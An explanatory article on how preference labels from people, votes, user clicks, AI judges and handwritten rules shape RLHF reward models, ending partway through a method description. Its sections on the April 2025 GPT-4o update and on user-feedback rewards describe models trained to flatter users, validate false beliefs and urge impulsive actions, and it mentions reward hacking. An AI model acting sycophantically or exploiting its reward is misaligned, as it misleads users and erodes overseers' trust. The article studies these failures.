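# Heuristic, partial and automated preference labels in learned rewards

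## How preference labels become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness, tact or good style. A labeller compares two outputs for the same request and records which is better. This record is called a preference label. Developers use these labels to train a second model, the reward model, to give any output a score. Training then adjusts the original system, called the policy, so that its outputs score well. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one of several stages in training chat assistants.

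People make only some of the comparisons used to learn a reward. Votes, simple rules and other AI models supply the rest, and the policy then trains on that reward.

### One comparison, from label to policy

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives an example in which a user writes, "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking." One answer bluntly tells the user that they'll be fine and should practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges the stress, suggests one quick run-through and a couple of points to remember, and tells the user to rest. Neither answer is wrong, but if the labeller picks the warmer one, the dataset gains a row with the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Some labelling interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, on a scale of five or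 eight points, but developers commonly reduce the rating to a win or loss before training.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its reading of a prompt and answer into one number. To train it, developers need a rule that links two numbers to a choice. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

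Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2.2 gives 90%. Read backwards, the gap between two scores is the log-odds of the preference, ln(p / (1 − p)). Training minimises the following loss, averaged over all labels:

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

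If both answers to the nervous speaker have the same score, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 if the warm answer leads by 1 and rises to 1.31 if the blunt answer leads by 1. One label moves the scores only slightly, but over many thousands of labels the model picks up whatever features the chosen answers tend to share. In this example the feature might be warmth or length, since the warm answer is about twice as long, and a single label cannot separate the two.

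*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions built into the rule: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference between scores matters, and labels are independent of one another and of who gave them. It adds that these often fail in practice. The third assumption means that a raw score has no absolute meaning, because adding the same constant to every answer's score does not change any prediction.

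The next step is to train the policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual objective, which is to maximise the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The optimal policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With β at 0.5, a reward lead of 1 multiplies the odds of the warm answer over the blunt one by about 7. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. A mild preference or mistake in the labels can therefore become near-certain behaviour.

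Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common shortcut that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It treats the policy's shift in log-probability, multiplied by β, as the reward. Another common shortcut, best-of-N, leaves the policy unchanged, draws N outputs for a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

### Where labels come from

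A label can come from a person, whether a crowdworker, a specialist or an ordinary user. It can also come from a heuristic that stands in for judgment, such as a vote count, the length of the answer or the size of the model that wrote it. A third source is an AI judge, a language or vision-language model asked which output is better. A fourth is an existing reward model, which scores both outputs so that the higher one can be marked as chosen. The loss above is the same whatever the source, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the source determines which distinctions the reward model can learn.

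The cost of human labels pushes developers away from using them. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while one from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. Labels from specialists cost even more. *JudgmentBench* (2026) collected 1,530 pairwise judgments and 1,539 rubric scores from 51 lawyers and valued their time at $48,500, or roughly $16 per judgment or score. Human labelling is also slow. Lambert describes contracts that deliver labels in weekly batches, with mathematics and coding work booked weeks ahead.

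In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic preference data bought for the same sum. They estimated that a human-labelled pair cost $1.30, while a pair written by one AI model and labelled by another cost between one and two cents. Most of the synthetic cost came from having the AI judge vote 32 times on every pair. For helpfulness, $1,000 therefore bought 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones. They trained three small open models on each kind of data. Synthetic data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off. The best human dataset never caught up on summarisation, and on helpfulness it did so only at $13,000 and for two of the three models.

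An AI judge also decided which trained model's answers were better, so those results may favour AI labels to some degree. Models trained on one of the human datasets, which inferred preferences heuristically from Reddit scores, did worse than the untrained baseline. AI labels cost around a hundred times less, so a developer might understandably start with them, but whether that is wise depends on what kind of mistakes they contain.

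### Random and systematic error

Random label errors are mistakes unrelated to the content of the outputs, such as a slip of the mouse or a moment of inattention. Let a share p of careful labellers prefer answer 1, and let each label flip with probability e. Answer 1 then wins on the record either through a true preference that survives, with probability p(1 − e), or through a contrary one that flips, with probability (1 − p)e. The sum is

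(1 − 2e)p + e

For p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, this comes to 0.74. The log-odds and the reward gap both fall from 2.20 to 1.05, but answer 1 still gets the higher reward, as it will for any flip rate below one half. *ROPO* (2024), a paper on preference training with noisy labels, proves that the ideal DPO policy gives exactly this diluted probability.

Dilution of this kind mostly increases the number of labels needed. For closely matched answers, finding the better one takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, or about 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 0.2. A developer who knows e can also correct for the dilution by solving for p. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) uses a training method that assumes a known flip rate, though in practice the rate is tuned by cross-validation. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives conditions under which a model that reproduces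 the order in noisy labels also recovers the true order with high probability. In a test with 300,000 labels, of which 33.6% differed from their noiseless versions, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found the same scaling trend as with clean labels, though with a slightly looser fit. Its theory predicts that trend for noisy labels only when there are more comparisons.

Random error is less benign in how it compresses strong preferences. At a flip rate of 0.2, no answer can win more than 80% of its comparisons. A true preference of 90% shows up as 74%, and one of 98.8% as 79%. A terrible answer and a clumsy one therefore look more alike when each is compared directly with a good answer.

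Systematic label errors favour some feature of the outputs, and collecting more labels does not correct them. Suppose a question about how to sleep better has a short, plain answer and a long one full of headings, and 60% of careful readers would prefer the short one, a log-odds of 0.41 in its favour. If the labeller gives the longer answer a log-odds bonus of 1 for length alone, the short answer's log-odds fall to −0.59 and it wins 36% of the time. With a hundred labels, the estimate of this rate is uncertain by about five percentage points either way. With ten thousand, the uncertainty falls to half a point, but the estimate is still centred on 36% instead of 60%.

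*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews findings that RLHF strongly amplifies a slight skew toward longer answers already present in preference data. The skew is hard to correct because people sometimes have good reason to prefer the longer answer. Two of the corrections the paper reviews weakened the link between reward and length, but they lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled failures on prompts where labellers preferred longer answers.

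Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how biased preference labels can increase sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's belief even when it is false. They assume infinitely many labels, which removes random error but not bias. If the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, the average reward favours agreement exactly when the labellers' log-odds, averaged over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer, favour the agreeing answer. Labellers can prefer agreement in most pairs without meeting this condition, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many weak preferences for agreement. When the reward is optimised by best-of-N, the change in how often a behaviour appears equals N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where g marks outputs that show the behaviour and U is an output's reward percentile among the starting model's outputs. A behaviour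 therefore becomes more common if it is over-represented among the highest-reward outputs.

To see how often this happens, they took factual questions in which the user voices a wrong belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more frequent on those prompts and less frequent on the others. The experiment measures bias in finished reward models, so it does not establish that the labellers introduced it, but the link between the bias and behaviour matched the theory's prediction.

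### Why agreement is a poor yardstick

Developers usually check an automated labeller by measuring its agreement with people, which is the share of pairs on which both choose the same output. Suppose people are right on 80% of pairs and an AI judge is right on 90%, with independent errors. They agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02), so their agreement is 74%. A judge that was always right would agree with people on only 80% of pairs, while one that made the same choices as people, including their mistakes, would agree on 100% but be right on only 80%.

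Without assuming that the errors are independent, we can infer even less from the agreement rate. If people are right 80% of the time, 74% agreement is compatible with a judge that is right on anywhere from 54% to 94% of pairs, depending on how often the judge and the people are wrong on the same pairs. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a study of whether AI judges favour their own answers, compared the pooled verdicts of three AI models with human choices on 100 pairs. It found 74% agreement and took this as validating the pooled verdicts as its gold standard. The verdicts may well be good, but the agreement rate can't establish that, and with 100 pairs it is uncertain by almost nine points in each direction.

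People also disagree with one another. In Banerjee and colleagues' check on 50 pairs per task, two human annotators agreed on 80% of helpfulness comparisons but only 60% of summary comparisons, where chance agreement would be about 50%. The AI judge that scored the trained models agreed with one annotator on 78% of the summary comparisons and with the other on 66%, more than the annotators agreed with each other. A separate judge, which had labelled the training pairs, matched its own majority verdict in 92% of its votes on helpfulness, but Banerjee and colleagues caution that this consistency does not imply a match with human preferences. Repeated votes average out a judge's random errors but not its systematic ones.

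Adding more labellers fails in the same way if their errors have a common cause. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found, for instance, that four of five AI judges favoured markdown formatting much more than human readers did. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can also bias many human raters in the same direction at once, and that quality control based on agreement then leaves the bias in place.

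The same problem affects the most common test of a reward model, its accuracy on held-out labels. If every preference in a dataset splits 74 to 26, a perfect reward model predicts 74% of the labels. If the labeller always picks the longer answer, a reward model that counts words predicts 100%. The word counter scores higher because accuracy measures how well a reward predicts its own labels. It is still the less valid of the two, where validity is the degree to which a reward measures what people want. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. This understates the bias in human labels, given what is known about length and flattery, but if the rule is even roughly right, held-out accuracy will tend to make AI labels look better than they are.

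### What perfect comparisons leave out

Even labels free of both kinds of error would not record how much better the better answer was. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) ask in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* how good a policy can get from ideal comparisons. They allow unlimited computing power and unlimited labels without noise or bias, available on demand for every query and pair of strategies. They assume that each response has a numerical utility and that training only selects among strategies the model acquired earlier. They also assume that queries far outnumber both the strategies and the model's internal representations, so the model cannot pick the ideal strategy for each query.

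Under these assumptions, for any starting model and any algorithm that uses only comparisons, some utility function makes the trained policy worse than the best reachable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as √|S|, where |S| is the number of strategies. This is a worst-case result, so it does not establish how common such cases are.

Their small example, with numbers filled in, shows the cause. The model cannot distinguish three queries, so it must use one strategy for all of them.

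| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Standard RLHF in effect gives a strategy one point for each other strategy it beats on each query. A gets 4 points, C gets 3 and B gets 2, so training selects A, although C is the best overall. If every 0.9 were changed to 0.1, A would be the right choice, but all the comparisons would stay the same, so no algorithm could distinguish the two situations using only the labels.

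Some noise in preference labels can help. If labellers choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model describes, a 60–40 split indicates a small difference in utility and a 90–10 split a large one. Earlier work relied on this to prove that RLHF can succeed. Zhao and colleagues reply that nobody can verify that real disagreement follows the formula. They add that under a variant in which choice probabilities are proportional to utility, the worst-case shortfall is still at least of order |S|. A pipeline that keeps only the majority verdict of repeated AI votes discards the size of the split.

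They see backtracking, where a model stops to check and revise its reasoning, as a practical example. Like strategy C, it wastes a little effort on easy problems but rescues the answer on hard ones. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they paired two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. An AI judge, used in place of a human labeller, preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of pairs. Human labellers might choose differently, and pairs of correct answers show only the effort backtracking wastes, not the answers it rescues. As a remedy, they point to an earlier result in voting theory that a few numeric scores, whose number grows only with the square of log |S|, are enough to keep the shortfall within a constant factor. Such scores could flag especially poor answers or record the size of a preference, but they too would have to track true utility,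 and how to calibrate them remains an open question.

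## Votes and thumbs-up as labels: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Votes on public websites are among the easiest preference labels to collect, because people have already cast them for their own reasons. Researchers trained reward models on such votes before chatbots had a mass audience. Chatbot companies later collected a similar signal from their own users through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

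### Stack Exchange votes

Few datasets of human comparisons existed when Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, turned to Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Readers there vote answers up or down, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. Each answer got a score:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

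An answer with a negative vote count scored −1. The researchers then drew two differently scored answers to the same question and labelled the higher-scoring one as better.

Suppose one answer has 60 upvotes, and another has 12 upvotes and the asker's acceptance. The first scores log₂(61) = 5.93, which rounds to 6. The second scores log₂(13) = 3.70, which rounds to 4, and acceptance raises it to 5, so the first answer is labeled as better. If the first had 40 upvotes, it would also have scored 5, and the two could not have formed a pair. Since the label keeps only the order of the scores, the logarithm mainly serves to exclude many pairs with similar votes and to make the asker's acceptance worth about as much as doubling the upvotes.

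This method produced 5.8 million training pairs. Askell and colleagues trained a model on these vote-based pairs first, then on a small set of task-specific comparisons. The first stage helped most when those comparisons were scarce. It also worked better when they simply labeled the winner of each pair good and the loser bad. They suspected that a model trained on the full ranking had to unlearn the forum's ordering later.

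Developers still train on votes, though no longer with the 2021 recipe. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs to train models of up to 72 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen team put the result into its own RLHF pipeline. Human labels for that many pairs would have cost almost $20 million at Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 per pair. Training on more votes made the models better at spotting flawed answers and the largest one better at recognising correct ones, but it did not similarly improve their predictions of subjective preferences.

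Part of the problem was that the model favoured longer answers more than voters did. Early in training, it matched the voters' choice on 82% of the pairs where they had preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those where they had preferred the shorter one. Further training reduced this exaggeration but could not remove the voters' own preference for longer answers.

It also matters who cast the votes. Wang and colleagues trained the same model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites, then tested how often each version predicted people's choices between chatbot answers. The Stack Exchange version was right 62.8% of the time, the Quora version 60.2% and the Reddit version 55.1%. Guessing would give 50%.

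### The update and its withdrawal

In the spring of 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI released an update to the model on 24 and 25 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It published a brief explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then a longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

For each update, OpenAI trains a base model on examples of ideal answers and then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once, for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of these changes added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT.

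Users noticed the result almost immediately. The model showered them with compliments and called them geniuses. It even saw potential in one user's joke proposal for a café that would serve soggy cereal. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and acknowledged that such behaviour can raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

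Results from OpenAI's offline tests of the update, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, as did those from an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version. No pre-launch test measured sycophancy. The A/B test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it partly checked the model against the same kind of clicks that had trained it, and a flattering model would pass if users gave flattery a thumbs-up.

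The doubts came from people who had talked with the model at length. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but that they were more concerned about tone and style and had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees and is less favourable to OpenAI. Three employees described a Slack channel that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created to discuss the version's sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI weighed a warning against good metrics and decided to launch.

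The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and restored an earlier version of the model over the next two days. It then promised to treat problems with behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give hands-on testers more say, try an opt-in trial phase and announce even subtle updates. OpenAI planned to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily in the reward, but it did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

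### How far the thumbs were to blame

OpenAI could establish what it had changed, what its tests had shown and why it had launched, but it was less sure what had caused the sycophancy. Its "early assessment" was that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model more sycophantic. It believed that they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

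Hill and Valentino-DeVries were more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams found the cause was too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. That may be right, but OpenAI's two posts don't report the direct test, which would be to train the same model again without the thumbs signal.

It is at least arithmetically possible for changes that are harmless on their own to make the reward favor flattery when combined. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 below an honest one, and two separate changes each add 0.2 to the flattering answer. Flattery still trails by 0.1 with either change alone, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem, but it leads by 0.1 with both. If β, the weight on staying close to the starting model, is 0.1, training with one change multiplies the starting odds of the flattering answer by 0.37, and training with both multiplies them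 by 2.7.

There is reason to doubt that thumbs ratings caused all of GPT-4o's sycophancy. The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the same of "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI added the extra reward signal only in April, so it cannot explain the earlier flattery, though the company had already been using thumbs ratings in some form.

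The other reason is that sycophancy often appears before any preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three open model families after each stage of training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present once the models had learned to imitate example answers.

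One of the three tests counts how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that such a rate does not separate how far a user's claim moves the model from how firmly the model first held its answer. If that test is left out, preference training raised sycophancy in three of the remaining six combinations, which is weaker evidence that preference training is not to blame. Yang and colleagues also did not study a reward built from thumbs ratings. But OpenAI's updates include a new round of imitation training, so some of the April model's flattery could have come from that round.

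*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, provides better evidence about the signal itself. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user would leave a heart on a chatbot's message. They then trained three versions of the same chatbot that differed only in whether this reward had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3.

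The replies also became more positive and bubbly, and scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Users often leave a heart when they end a conversation warmly, and a model trained with too much weight on hearts learned to produce closings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The experiment measured hearts and tone rather than thumbs and sycophancy, but it isolates the effect of a user-approval reward, which OpenAI's account does not.

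### What a click records

Clicks reflect more than the quality of an answer. People also click because an answer agrees with them or because they are in a good mood. On public sites, early or prominently placed answers have an advantage because more people see them. Most people never click. On Meta's chatbot, about one message in a thousand got a heart, and hearts were concentrated in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing. Refusals rarely got one, so the reward model sometimes gave appropriate refusals low scores. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of the training data, with only marginal success.

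These errors are systematic, so collecting more clicks will not average them out. Suppose 1,000 people ask whether to put their savings into a café and get a frank warning, while another 1,000 get encouragement. On reflection, 600 of the first group and 400 of the second would call their answer good advice. But people seldom click thumbs-up on bad news. If one in 200 of those 600 people clicks thumbs-up, and one in 50 of those 400, the warning gets 3 thumbs-up and the encouragement gets 8, so the labels favour the worse advice.

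A click also comes too early to reflect how the advice turned out. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Conversations with such signs received a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. The share fell below the baseline when users had acted on the assistant's guidance in ways that conflicted with their own values. Some of them had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude and immediately regretted it. A thumbs-up given when the draft appeared would still have counted in the draft's favour.

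Waiting to see whether users come back does not necessarily solve this. In the experiments of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who had talked with a sycophantic model trusted it more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again. Four OpenAI employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to the version that became the April update. If OpenAI measures long-term satisfaction by return visits, it may reward the same flattery on a longer delay. (Labels from an AI judge can lean towards flattery as well, so replacing the users is no sure cure.)

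### The case for listening to users

Paid labellers have their own bias. They follow researchers' guidelines and usually judge answers to other people's requests, and Han and colleagues argue that their choices may not match what ordinary users care about. Users know what they were trying to do, and their clicks provide more labels than any rating project can and keep up with changes in how people use the product.

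These reactions also carry some information. Among new users of Meta's chatbot, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts went with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same rise went with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. These are correlations, and returning is an imperfect sign of benefit, as the sycophancy experiments show. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the heart-predicting reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts, but this shows only that the model predicts hearts well. Han and colleagues warn that, used alone, it would mainly capture positive tone.

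Thumbs-down may be more useful than thumbs-up. OpenAI observed that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a developer can investigate complaints without training a model to avoid them. Users also exposed the problems with the April update within two days by describing them in their own words. The A/B test had recorded users' reactions only as clicks and return visits, so it missed what they could explain in writing.

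Recommender systems rely most heavily on user behaviour. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) argues that training directly on user feedback reduces reward hacking, where a system earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward, because the feedback reflects real preferences. In live tests of its video recommender, training on direct feedback raised watch time by 0.610%, compared with 0.537% for using a reward model. But the feedback was based on viewing duration, so the test largely shows that the system improved at what it was trained on. Without a reward model, the system can't exploit that model's flaws, but it can still exploit viewers' habits.

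Commercial incentives also favor a more validating model. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal memo in October set a goal of increasing daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

### Votes against AI preferences

If votes reward popularity, a developer might hope that an AI model's judgment of answers is closer to what people want. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, compared the two using 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They ranked each answer only against others to the same question, to remove differences in traffic between questions, and sorted the answers into four levels of engagement. For 900 questions, they took one real answer at each level and asked four AI models to write answers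 aimed at the same levels. "AI preference" in this study therefore mostly means what a model changes when asked to write a more popular answer.

An AI extractor scored every answer for logic, emotional appeal and expression, and its scores closely matched human raters' scores on a sample. In answers meant to get more engagement, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. Among the real answers, explicit logic was slightly negatively associated with engagement, while vivid expression and emotional appeal were positively associated with it.

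To measure this mismatch, Zhang and colleagues trained a predictor on the scores of the AI-written answers. It ranked other AI-written answers almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but its correlation on real answers was −0.07. Four AI judges did little better on the real answers. Three had correlations at or slightly below zero, and Claude reached 0.18. A predictor trained on the real answers' scores reached 0.36, which still left most of the ranking unexplained.

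These results would count against the AI judges only if votes were the right standard, and Zhang and colleagues explicitly do not treat them as one. Comparing answers to the same question does not remove the effects of timing, the author's reputation or the site's own ranking. Their human evaluation also gives reason to doubt the votes. A hundred annotators, who could not see the votes, compared AI-written answers with real ones and chose which they would rather like or endorse. They preferred the AI answer, with its heavily reasoned style, in 60.4% of 134 pairs, although they judged it the less human-looking one in 93.3% of them.

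On this evidence, neither measure represents what people want. Votes show what won attention on a particular site, and the AI answers reflect a model's prediction of what will win it. The annotators' choices come closer, but the annotators were university students judging answers to questions they had not asked. The real answers in the benchmark also include unpopular ones, so beating them 60% of the time is a modest result. The annotators did not compare popular real answers with unpopular ones, which would have tested the votes directly.

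## Stretching a small labelled set with written rules or probes

In partial labelling, a developer who can't afford to have people label every pair of answers pays for labels on a small share and extends them to the rest automatically. One way is to find simple features that the preferred answers share, such as length, and write rules that pick answers with those features. Another is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the numbers a language model computes internally as it reads an answer.

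### How rules vote

Rule-based labelling comes from weak supervision, which trains on many cheap, unreliable labels instead of a few careful ones. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) built *Snorkel*, a system in which experts write short programs called labelling functions. Each function either gives a label or abstains. One example, for medical papers, checks whether the word "causes" appears between the names of a chemical and a disease. A function's coverage is the share of cases it labels, and its accuracy is the share of those labels that are correct.

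Functions often conflict, so Snorkel fits a label model that estimates how far to trust each one. It needs no correct labels for this, only the pattern of agreement between functions. If rules i and j err independently and have accuracies aᵢ and aⱼ, then

2 × agreement(i, j) − 1 = (2aᵢ − 1)(2aⱼ − 1)

Suppose rules 1 and 2 agree on 62% of pairs, rules 1 and 3 on 56%, and rules 2 and 3 on 54%. If all three are better than chance, their accuracies must be 80%, 70% and 60%. Each vote is then weighted by its log-odds of being right, which are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41. If rule 1 picks answer A and the other two pick answer B, A has a 53% probability of being the better answer, although a simple majority would choose B. Snorkel fits a fuller statistical model to the same information.

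The estimates can be badly wrong if rules make the same errors. Ratner and colleagues describe ten rules, five of which always vote alike and are right half the time, while the other five are independent and right 99% of the time. A label model that assumes independence rates the five copies as perfect and the five good rules as coin flips. Snorkel can search for such correlations, and a later method, in *Training Complex Models with Multi-Task Weak Supervision* (2018), recovers the accuracies when given the dependencies between rules. Even then, the label model can only find what the rules have in common, so if that is length, it will measure how well each rule tracks length.

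### Rules for preference

Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, tried this on four preference datasets. People labelled two of them. HH-RLHF has about 169,000 pairs in which Anthropic's crowdworkers chose the more helpful and less harmful reply, and MT-Bench has about 3,300 comparisons made mostly by graduate students. The other two were versions of UltraFeedback that turn GPT-4's ratings into preferences in different ways.

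For the three larger datasets, the researchers kept the original labels on 10% of the pairs or fewer and looked for differences between chosen and rejected answers. Chosen answers tended to be longer, harder to read and more positive in tone. They also tended to contain more numbers and have a less varied vocabulary, measured as unique words divided by total words. The researchers wrote a rule for each of these features, and another that counted telltale phrases suggested by GPT-4. A rule gave no label if the two answers tied, or if their values fell outside the range where the feature seemed to matter.

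On HH-RLHF, three more rules penalised offensive, harmful or obscene words. In the AI-labelled data, harmful words were slightly more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones (235 against 200 in one version). Hauptvogel and colleagues chose not to write a rule rewarding these words because they doubted the pattern would hold in new data. That was sensible, but it means the rules also reflect the researchers' own judgement about which correlations to use.

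| Dataset | Labelled by | Accuracy of the length rule | Accuracy of all rules combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | People | 52.4% | 53.2% |
| UltraFeedback, first version | GPT-4 | 57.0% | 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback, recalculated | GPT-4 | 67.4% | 66.0% |
| MT-Bench | People | 70.0% | 67.8% |

These figures come from the pairs the researchers used to design the rules. On the remaining pairs, the combined labels were right 53.0% of the time for HH-RLHF, 56.6% for the first version of UltraFeedback and 64.5% for the recalculated one. The most accurate rule on HH-RLHF, for offensive words, was right 60% of the time but labelled only 1.3% of pairs. For the last two datasets in the table, the other rules added nothing to the length rule, since picking the longer answer, and choosing at random when the length rule gave no label, would have been slightly more accurate than the label model.

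The label model was also badly overconfident. In one HH-RLHF run, it gave 67,176 of 137,484 labels a confidence of at least 90%. If those labels had been 90% accurate and the rest right half the time, about 70% of all labels would have been right, instead of the actual 53%. A likely cause is double counting, because several of the rules partly measure length. Longer answers usually repeat more words and have room for more numbers.

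None of the rules checks facts, so the combined rules can reject a correct answer. When a prompt asked for the year Nebraska joined the union, one reply gave the correct answer, "1867", and the other asked "What year?" The human labeller chose "1867", but the combined rules chose "What year?" On another question, about how to reach the dark web, the label model confidently picked a long, detailed answer, while the labeller preferred a short, direct one.

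### When the added labels helped

Hauptvogel and colleagues then trained reward models on the original labels plus varying numbers of rule-made labels, starting with those the label model was most confident about. They tested each reward model on held-out original labels and reported F1, which is close to accuracy when the two classes are balanced.

| Dataset | Original labels | F1 with no rule labels | Best F1 with rule labels (number added) | F1 with every remaining pair rule-labelled |
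|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 14,472 | 59.5 | 57.7 (956) | 52.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 1,448 | 53.1 | 54.1 (1,051) | 51.7 |
| UltraFeedback, first version | 4,838 | 64.3 | 64.7 (476) | 58.3 |
| UltraFeedback, first version | 968 | 58.1 | 60.8 (2,106) | 58.8 |
| UltraFeedback, recalculated | 5,726 | 71.6 | 73.5 (692) | 65.6 |
| UltraFeedback, recalculated | 1,146 | 65.1 | 68.3 (453) | 64.5 |

Rule labels helped most when there were few original labels and the researchers added only a few hundred or a couple of thousand high-confidence ones. These gains are somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the test set to choose how many to add. When the rules labelled all the remaining data, the reward model ended up about as accurate as the rules, even when the original labels alone had produced a better model. On HH-RLHF, doubling the human labels from 7,236 to 14,472 raised F1 from 56.1 to 59.5,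 while adding rule labels to either set lowered it.

MT-Bench looks like the main exception. The researchers had two small open models answer prompts from other datasets and used the rules to label the resulting pairs. Adding about 16,600 of these to some 900 human-labelled pairs raised F1 from 71.23% to 78.24%. But the test set had only 386 samples, so the gain amounts to about 27 of them. The researchers tried 13 quantities of added labels, and the scores ranged from 71.7% to 78.2%, with no steady trend and an average gain of three points. All 13 beat the baseline, but the baseline was run only once, and an unusually low score on that run would inflate every gain. Since the length rule alone reached 70% on MT-Bench, the added labels may mostly have strengthened a preference for length that was also present in the test labels. The study did not train a chatbot against any of these rewards,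 so it doesn't show how that preference would affect one.

Weak supervision can now use models instead of handwritten rules. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combines the outputs of reward models and AI judges to assess whether an answer is correct.

### Letting a probe label the rest

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, replace the rules with a probe. They found that a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, differ on average between preferred and rejected answers, even before any preference training. Their method has five steps:

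1. Collect labels for up to 500 pairs from the people whose preferences matter.
2. Run each answer, together with its prompt, through the model and save the activations at the last token, in three layers near the middle of the network.
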